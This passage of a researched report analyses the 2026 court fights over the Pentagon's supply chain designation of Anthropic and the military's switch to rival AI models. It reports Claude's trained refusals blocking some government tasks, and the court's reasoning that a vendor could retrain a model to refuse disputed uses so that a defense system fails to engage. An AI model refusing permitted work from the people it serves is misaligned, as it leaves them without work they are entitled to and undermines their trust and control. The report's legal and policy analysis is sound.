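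Anthropic met the first requirement because Hegseth had labeled it an "adversary" and a security risk. It had also lost the right to compete for federal work. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court had held that a similar mix of stigma and lost eligibility required notice and a chance to reply. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma because its revenue was growing. Lin gave that argument little weight because the growth came after her injunction had blocked the measures.

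Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it had no warning of the factual case against it and learned the details only after suing. Lin found that the lack of warning mattered because Michael's memorandum rested on "a core misunderstanding" of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. The government pointed out that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards, but that is enough only in an emergency, and Lin found none. Hegseth's decision to keep using Claude for six months also makes an emergency hard to believe.

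### Breach of section 3252

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Michael argued that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin held that the law was aimed at "covert acts or hacks", and that openly insisting on contract terms was neither. She wrote that if being difficult or hard to trust were enough, the law would put no real limit on the secretary.

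She also found three breaches of procedure:

- Hegseth stated in boilerplate language that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative.
- He had to explain to congressional committees which alternatives he had considered. His six identical letters did not discuss any.
- Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that a reorganization had given his office the job, but the department had not changed the rule.

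The government called these errors harmless. Lin would not assume that Hegseth would have made the same decision with fuller information.

Hegseth's third aim, a ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic, failed even more clearly in the sweeping form he had announced. The government conceded that no law allowed him to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, and argued only that his post announcing the ban had no legal effect. But he had never withdrawn the post, and in March the government's lawyer had refused to accept an order blocking the ban. Lin held that the post was a final decision, which took effect "immediately" and which the Pentagon could enforce by quietly giving no further contracts to companies that disobeyed.

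### Arbitrary decision-making and pretext

Federal law also lets a court set aside an agency's decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The test is deferential, so a judge may not overturn a decision just because they would prefer another policy. But an agency loses if it ignores an important part of the problem, gives reasons that contradict its own evidence, or offers an explanation that is not the real one.

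Lin found all three faults. Hegseth had not considered alternatives, and the record did not support Michael's technical claims. She also concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The memorandum was dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. The government cited a Supreme Court case that allows officials to start with a preference, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. Lin added that the government's change of theory, from remote shutdown to model poisoning, suggested officials were looking for reasons to support a decision they had already made.

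### What Anthropic lost

Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won on four of its five claims. Anthropic lost on its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers by telling every agency to stop using its products. It had cited a few procurement laws in passing, and Lin held that alleging the president broke a statute does not automatically amount to a constitutional claim. The loss had little practical effect because she had already found that carrying out his order was unlawful retaliation.

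One of the four wins, under a law that forbids agencies to impose penalties without legal authority, was partial. Anthropic won this claim against the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Four bodies that had taken no part, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won on every claim.

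### Signs that the government wanted Claude

Trump had written of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." Lin cited three occasions when officials had acted as though they did: Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security; Michael's "very close" email, sent a day after the designation; and the White House's talks with the company about Mythos. She also cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA had begun deploying it. The government gave the court no evidence explaining why it would do this with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

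Michael's email is the most telling of these. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memorandum. A new contract would have kept Claude inside military systems, and it is hard to see why he would want that if he believed what he had written.

Lin used this evidence to test whether the security concerns were sincere. She did not find that the government depended on Anthropic, and parts of her order suggest that some agencies could manage without it. The Treasury had removed the company's models within a week of Trump's order. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The evidence Lin used strongly suggests that officials wanted Anthropic's models, but it does not show how much worse off the government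 would have been without them.

### The military's need for certainty

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticized the ruling the next day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. He wrote that a company is free to criticize the government or turn down its business, but should not become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He added that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology is a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

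This is a good argument against signing a contract on Anthropic's terms, but Lin did not say the Pentagon had to sign one. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and could remove Claude with its ordinary purchasing powers. Thayer's point about intent also does not help much under section 3252, because that law requires an adversary and some form of subversion, not just an uncertain supplier.

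The Pentagon replied that if it only stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could still reach its systems through other contractors' products. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that ordinary rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors. The rule she cited as an example is not a complete answer, because it covers only companies that the government has suspended or excluded, or is moving to exclude, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon may therefore have had a real problem with subcontractors, but that would not justify calling Anthropic an adversary or cutting it off from agencies and companies that had nothing to do with the military.

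### What the injunction covers and where the appeals stand

Lin decided to set aside both the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive, and to issue a permanent injunction in a separate order. The government wanted her to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force. She refused because the errors went beyond procedure, and because the government had shown no harm from five months under the earlier injunction. She added the permanent injunction because setting aside Hegseth's actions would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order or retaliating again. She also refused to delay the injunction for seven days.

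The relief does not require anyone to buy Claude, and agencies may still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. It also did not affect the FASCSA designation.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, which would have given it until late October, but it is unclear whether it appealed. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the case as closed on 27 August, though only the proceedings before Lin ended then. Her order was still in effect in late September, according to a Bloomberg Law report quoted in PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The older appeal against the March injunction is probably largely moot, because a permanent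 order has replaced that temporary one.

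## The D.C. Circuit ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Lin's August ruling left the FASCSA designation in force because only the D.C. Circuit could review it. On 25 September 2026, that court upheld the designation by two votes to one, which was Hegseth's clearest legal victory of the dispute. But the majority relied on a milder argument than his department's original one, and the dissenting judge thought the law did not cover Anthropic.

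### How FASCSA works

FASCSA lets the head of an agency keep risky information technology out of the agency's systems. The opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The agency head notifies the supplier and gives it a chance to respond.
2. The agency head then states in writing that action is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
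3. The agency can then refuse to buy from the supplier and can stop its contractors from using the supplier in work for the agency.

In an urgent case, the agency head can act first and hear from the supplier afterwards, "as soon as practicable". Hegseth used this procedure, and Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the formal determination behind his notice until 19 March.

The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise ..." a product's design, operation or upkeep. The person's purpose must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works. Much of the case was about the word "manipulate".

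A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review it. Congress often sends challenges to agency decisions straight to an appeals court because the agency has already assembled the documents and no trial is needed. But an appeals court generally cannot be the first to hear other kinds of federal claims, so Anthropic had to file two cases, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing Lin's decision and did not have to accept her findings.

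### The refused stay and the May argument

Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March and asked the court for a stay two days later, which would have suspended the designation until the judges ruled. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that they decided the request by comparing the harm to each side. The judges did not say who was likely to win.

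The judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm. It had lost federal contracts and business customers, and it could not recover damages from the government even if it won. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes both passages. The war in Iran therefore counted heavily against Anthropic, even though the military was using Claude in that war.

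The order also gave Anthropic some encouragement. The judges called the questions in the case "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

In its April brief, Anthropic said it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reported. At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas said it hardly mattered which version the Pentagon was using now, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of ...". Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg reported. But Henderson said, according to Axios, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," and she called the designation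 "a spectacular overreach".

### Hegseth's second decision

Two days after the hearing, the judges asked both sides for more briefs. Anthropic filed its brief on 4 June, and later that day it told the court that it had received Hegseth's answer to its request for reconsideration. He had decided to keep the designation. Anthropic filed a second petition, apparently to challenge this refusal, and the court combined the two cases on 24 June. It also ordered another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

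Hegseth's refusal helped him in court. He had skipped the hearing that FASCSA normally requires before a designation, so he had to give Anthropic one afterwards. The reconsideration let the government argue that Anthropic had received its chance to respond and had failed to change his mind.

### Whether "manipulate" requires malice

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the definition for hostile states and other bad actors, so "manipulate" must involve bad intent. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates the model's design to deny users some of its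 functions.

Katsas called this a "certainty", not merely a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but in his view the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The statute's wording gives him some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed verbs and wrote "any person" where it could have written "any adversary".

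Henderson dissented on this point alone. She relied on a common rule for reading laws, under which a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. After "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she argued, "or otherwise manipulate" should cover only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found the same purpose in the history of the law, which Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors". A company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not doing anything of the kind, so in her view Anthropic was not a supply chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary gives her view as the opposite, probably because someone left out a "not".)

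In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, she also described what the ruling would mean for a contractor whose terms the Pentagon dislikes: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Henderson's reading is more convincing, because the majority's definition covers almost every company. Any manufacturer arranges and controls the design of its product, and most products cannot do everything a customer might want. Other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company might now count as a risk because it can send updates or cut off customers who do not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same would apply to a logistics company that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

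The majority's best answer is that even when a supplier meets the definition, the agency head can designate it only after finding that excluding it is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. These requirements would be a better safeguard if the court had examined the findings closely, but it deferred heavily to Hegseth on both.

CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, so it naturally dislikes the result. But Henderson, an appointee of Republican president George H. W. Bush, has much the same worry about the breadth of the definition.

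### The case for distrusting a supplier that can retrain its model

By September the government had abandoned Michael's claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Katsas held that the designation could stand without that claim, because Anthropic trains the model and can supply new versions.

The argument starts with how Anthropic makes Claude. The company blocks some tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The Pentagon can test whether a model refuses the requests on a known list, but it is much harder to predict how the model will apply broad principles to a situation nobody has thought to test.

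The contract dispute made this more worrying. If a supplier of ordinary equipment thinks the military is breaking its contract, it can complain or go to court, but the equipment keeps working in the meantime. Anthropic could instead train the next version of Claude to refuse the disputed use. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Keeping the old version would be a poor alternative, because it would soon be far behind what other militaries were using.

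This is the Pentagon's best argument in the dispute. It does not require anyone at Anthropic to be hostile or dishonest. If anything, it is stronger if Amodei is sincere, since a company that believes in its limits is more likely to build them into its product.

The evidence for it was weaker. Katsas cited occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. At the hearing, the government had mentioned refusals at the Pentagon and the CDC, according to Courthouse News. Lin had noted that the CDC refusals involved the commercial model. Katsas also cited the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation, which RedState identifies as the raid on Maduro. He wrote that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. None of these incidents shows that Anthropic trained Claude Gov to enforce the two restrictions.

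The argument would also apply to OpenAI, Google or xAI, which all train and update their own models. Anthropic differed because it had openly declined to promise that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose. That is a good reason to prefer a supplier that has made the promise, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk. Katsas, however, asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and his answer to that narrower question is easier to defend.

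### Whether a milder measure was available

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could simply have ended its contracts, and that the designation did more damage because it labeled the company a threat to national security. Katsas doubted that the designation was more damaging. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and reasoned that cancelling the contracts while citing the same security concerns would have hurt its reputation just as much. He also accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

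The valuation makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the designation was hurting it. Lin had discounted similar evidence of growth because her injunction was blocking the measures before her, but the FASCSA designation was in force the whole time. Still, a company can grow quickly while losing customers to an unfair label, and the judges had accepted in April that Anthropic was losing business.

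A better reason for using FASCSA is the Pentagon's concern that Claude could still reach it through other contractors' products.

### Due process in an emergency

Katsas held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly, and he pointed to the war with Iran. In his view, Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

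Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could hardly have faced an emergency if it kept using Claude Gov and working with the company. The court answered that this work was limited. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called that answer "seemingly counterfactual", and the use of Claude in the Iran campaign suggests the firm was right. A fairer defense of the Pentagon is that it urgently needed to stop building new systems around Claude, even if removing the old ones would take months.

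The majority also treated the missing steps as harmless, reasoning that hearing Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes this phrase from Anthropic's rehearing petition. The claim was probably true, but it is a poor reason for skipping a hearing, because the point of a hearing is to reach the official before he has committed himself. Hegseth had told the public on 27 February that his decision was final, and by June he had spent three months defending it.

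### Contract terms or speech

On the First Amendment claim, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation had harmed the company. But he found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the harm. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public campaigning on AI safety, and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. It excluded Anthropic only when the company refused a contract term that the department considered essential.

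Lin had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history, because the Pentagon had also worked under the usage restrictions in those years. The earlier good relations do not prove either judge right, because the demand for all lawful uses and the public argument about it grew at the same time, in the winter of 2025–26.

Katsas was probably right that refusing the term would have been enough to get Anthropic excluded, since Hegseth made his threat before Amodei's public refusal. But "no causal connection" goes too far, because in his memorandum Michael counted Anthropic's hostility in the press as part of the risk.

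### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts disagreed mostly because the two supply chain laws are worded differently. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" and some form of subversion, while FASCSA covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in her case, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic can therefore be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other without either judge being wrong.

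The wording also explains part of the apparent disagreement about facts. Claude's refusals at the CDC did not help the government in California because they were not evidence of sabotage. But they do show that training can stop Claude from doing a government task, which was all Katsas needed.

Lin and Katsas also disagreed on points that did not depend on the wording of the two laws. Both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is available, and the First and Fifth Amendments are the same in both courts. Lin found no sign that anyone had considered an alternative, while Katsas accepted Hegseth's reasons for a clean break. They also disagreed about whether there was an emergency, which Katsas found and Lin did not. Lin thought the record left it unclear why an Anthropic executive had asked about the use of Claude in a military operation, but Katsas treated that episode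 as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt the model.

The judges also differed in how much they trusted the government. CCIA quotes the majority as saying that national security assessments call for "more deference", while Lin had complained of an "empty invocation of national security". Katsas asked whether Hegseth's worries were reasonable, and Lin asked whether they were his real reason for acting. Someone who thinks judges should rarely second-guess a defense secretary in wartime will prefer the D.C. ruling. But deference is harder to justify on the First Amendment claim, because that claim depends on Hegseth's motives and not on military risk.

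Lin was also reviewing more extreme measures, including Trump's order to the whole government. A contract dispute explains the FASCSA designation much more easily, because the designation covered only work for the Pentagon.

The government needed to win only one of the cases to keep Claude out of military work. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position". The court did uphold the designation that excluded Claude, but it accepted that Anthropic meant well, whereas Michael's memorandum had described the company as a hostile party that might sabotage a war effort. The ruling also did not revive the wider bans that Lin had struck down, so Hegseth did not get the full separation between Anthropic and military contractors that he had announced in February.

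### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or en banc, before all of the court's active judges. Its petition argued that the majority had misread the law, that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a response, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company said the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

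Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supported the first of these arguments. He wrote that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, while Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, joined former national security officials and Catholic theologians in urging the court to take the case, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The September opinion lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and only one supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The institute also opposed the rehearing, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

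The government filed its opposition to rehearing on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the panel's remark in April about "novel and difficult" questions, or with a definition that could cover most software companies. The government can fairly say that such designations are rare, but a ruling that makes them easier to defend might also make them more common.

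Full courts seldom rehear cases, though several observers thought Anthropic had a better chance than most. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed to the dissent, the importance of the issues and the conflict with the California ruling. The conflict is the weakest of these reasons, because Lin is a trial judge outside the D.C. Circuit and the court need not follow her. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case. He counted three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

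In December 2025 the full D.C. Circuit agreed to reconsider a 2-1 ruling that would have let the Trump administration dismiss much of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit To Reconsider Injunction Barring CFPB Reductions In Force*. An order in the court's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025) lists 11 judges on the full court, seven of them appointed by Democratic presidents. If the membership has not changed, Anthropic needs six votes. It can probably count on Henderson's, at least on the meaning of the law. Some of the others may hesitate to overrule the Pentagon on a question of wartime supply, so a rehearing is a real possibility but far from certain.

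A rehearing alone would not bring Claude back. In the consumer bureau case, an earlier order protecting the staff stayed in effect while the full court considered the matter. But the judges denied Anthropic a stay in April, so the designation would probably remain in force until a final ruling. In the bureau's case, about four months passed between the panel's decision and the order granting a rehearing, and two more before argument. On a similar schedule, Anthropic would argue its case in spring 2027, long after the Pentagon's deadline for removing the company's models.

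By early December the full court had apparently not announced a decision. Congress could also settle the meaning of "manipulate" by amending FASCSA. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on a different subject, incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

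## Replacing Claude in military systems

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation four days before the Pentagon's 29 September deadline for removing Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had begun testing other companies' models in the first days of March, and by the time of the ruling it had moved most of its classified work to them.

### What it takes to replace a model

Putting a different model on a classified network is fairly easy, but the work around the model takes much longer. A source close to Palantir called the swap "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

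A new model needs security approval before it can run on the network. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon employee, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Joe Saunders, who runs the defense contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

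Developers then have to redo whatever they built around the old model. Maven relied on prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rewrite parts of its software. Pentagon developers also stood to lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

Finally, staff have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Staff who had learned to catch Claude's usual mistakes might miss different mistakes by its replacement. That risk is serious in software that helps choose targets, especially since some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI before the Minab school strike.

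Many users did not want to switch. In March, Air Force Times reported that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change and that others were preparing to return to Claude if the dispute ended. One official said people were using Microsoft Excel to manually do some data searches that Claude had done. A contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another senior official sympathized with frustrated developers but said they should not depend on one tool.

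### The new suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon had already signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three of its rivals, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to build prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the classified networks. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

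In February, Anthropic's rivals were not ready to replace Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who conceded that they "are just behind" in specialized government work. xAI became the second company approved for classified use in the last week of that month, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). In late March, insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could need months to come close to Claude for warfare. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

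In early May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The list made the Pentagon appear to have more replacements for Claude than it did. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide computing systems that run other companies' models. Reflection, a startup, had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nvidia offered its Nemotron models, which are open, so the military can inspect and modify them. The main candidates to replace Claude were still ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

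### Testing and the summer deployments

The Pentagon began testing rival models three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, a senior official said in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). It asked 25 "power users" which models they preferred. The tests continued through the spring, and in early June it was still unclear which model, if any, would replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

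By then Michael had admitted that the Pentagon was partly to blame for its difficulty. In May he told a New York Times reporter that relying so heavily on one company had been a mistake, even if that company seemed ahead of its competitors. In September he said it would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the best model changes every month and the military might have been stuck with one that fell behind.

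Concern about depending on one supplier is a sensible reason to add others, but not to expel Anthropic, because the Pentagon could have kept Claude as one of several models.

The removal order was slow to reach the rest of the military. The Air Force did not issue its own version until 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Even reporting every use was hard, because software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application depends on Claude.

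Within about a month, the Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove Anthropic's products for now, though it warned that the lawsuits could change this. A Pentagon official told the Times that the new guidance was temporary. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on a single language model for any of its work. The reversal suggests that removing Claude from suppliers' software was harder than removing it from the Pentagon's own, that officials feared losing in court, or both.

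On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, where Gemini had been available since December. This was separate from the classified migration. GenAI.mil is approved for sensitive but unclassified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute had stopped a plan to add Claude to the platform, so it had never run there.

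### How much had moved by October

Pentagon officials gave different figures for the classified migration. In mid-August, they told the Times that "close to 100%" of the systems that once used Claude Gov had switched and that Maven no longer used any Anthropic tools. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would move by the end of the month.

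Progress is unlikely to have gone backward. The August officials may have been counting systems while Michael was measuring work, or they may have rounded up generously. Michael's figure is more believable because he gave it on the record and it was less flattering. But he was responsible for the policy, and he did not say which systems made up the last 10%. If those were the hardest or most important ones, 90% would overstate how close the job was to finished.

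In early October a spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The Pentagon told the BBC the same thing, but the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven the week before.

That directly contradicts Michael's claim about Maven, but not the October statement, because the Pentagon could have removed the last of Claude around the 29 September deadline. Maven is a large system with many users, so Palantir may have moved its main functions months earlier while some older workflows kept running on Claude. In that case Michael was broadly right but wrong to say "all". Alternatively, the BBC's anonymous sources may have had out-of-date information, or Michael may simply have been wrong.

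The Pentagon probably removed Claude from nearly all its classified work by early October. That was about a month later than Hegseth had ordered, but much faster than Saunders had predicted. The department also became quicker at adopting new models. An official told the Times that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but did not say on which network.

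### Whether the replacements were as good

Michael said the change had "been great". He told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

He was in a position to know what users had told his department, but he had an obvious interest in the answer, and the Pentagon did not publish the results of its tests with the 25 power users. The comparison may also have been uneven. By September the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, so users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude. Grok's speed is also not evidence that its answers were accurate, and the contractor's complaint in March was about accuracy.

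His statement is still decent evidence that the military could work without Claude. A user who prefers the new ChatGPT to last winter's Claude has not lost much, even if Anthropic has since released something better. This is consistent with the warnings in February and March that rivals were months behind, because the Pentagon took months to switch.

An anonymous official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of those systems. GenAI.mil had no API access (a way for other software to use the models), could not work inside the official's email inbox, and did not let the official build agents.

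The comparison therefore shows how far a restricted government platform lagged behind a commercial product. It does not show that Claude is better than ChatGPT, because using ChatGPT at home might have saved just as much time. It also does not show what the military lost by expelling Anthropic, since Claude had never been on GenAI.mil and might have faced the same limits there. The official's complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the War Department's claim in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them on the platform. Perhaps the official lacked access, or wanted agents that could do more.

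Neither statement measures how well the new models performed in the classified work that mattered most. Measuring that would require comparing the models' errors and speed on the same intelligence or planning tasks, and the Pentagon has not published such a comparison.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept. Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* cites a report by the news site The Information that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose".

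But OpenAI also obtained limits close to the ones Anthropic wanted, and on surveillance they are nearly the same. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause, added on 2 March, that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Amodei had used purchased data as his main example of what the law fails to prevent. The clause covers only "deliberate" monitoring, so it might not stop the military from collecting Americans' data incidentally. Still, the Pentagon accepted it the day Michael signed his memorandum calling Anthropic a threat.

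The limit on weapons is weaker. Under the contract, the military will not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing where no such rule exists. OpenAI argues that its models could not run fully autonomous weapons anyway, because it supplies them only through the cloud and not on the weapons themselves. A weapon with a good enough connection might get around that practical obstacle. OpenAI also says the contract ties the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, even if the government later loosens them.

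OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, describes the restrictions more simply as no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It says they apply to the company's existing Pentagon work. The full principles are less absolute about weapons. They rule out systems that find, select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but do not require a person to approve each action. People could decide in advance what kinds of target a system may attack, where and for how long. OpenAI therefore appears to allow some systems that Anthropic's restriction would exclude.

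OpenAI's arrangement arguably gives it more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, because it runs its own safety system, can update the classifiers that check how people use the model, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude Gov nor change the model once it was installed. If the Pentagon's main fear was a supplier interfering during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

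The Pentagon can argue that OpenAI had accepted its authority to decide on lawful uses, while Anthropic had not. A supplier's intentions matter as well as its technical abilities. But OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, so the military still risks a dispute with a supplier.

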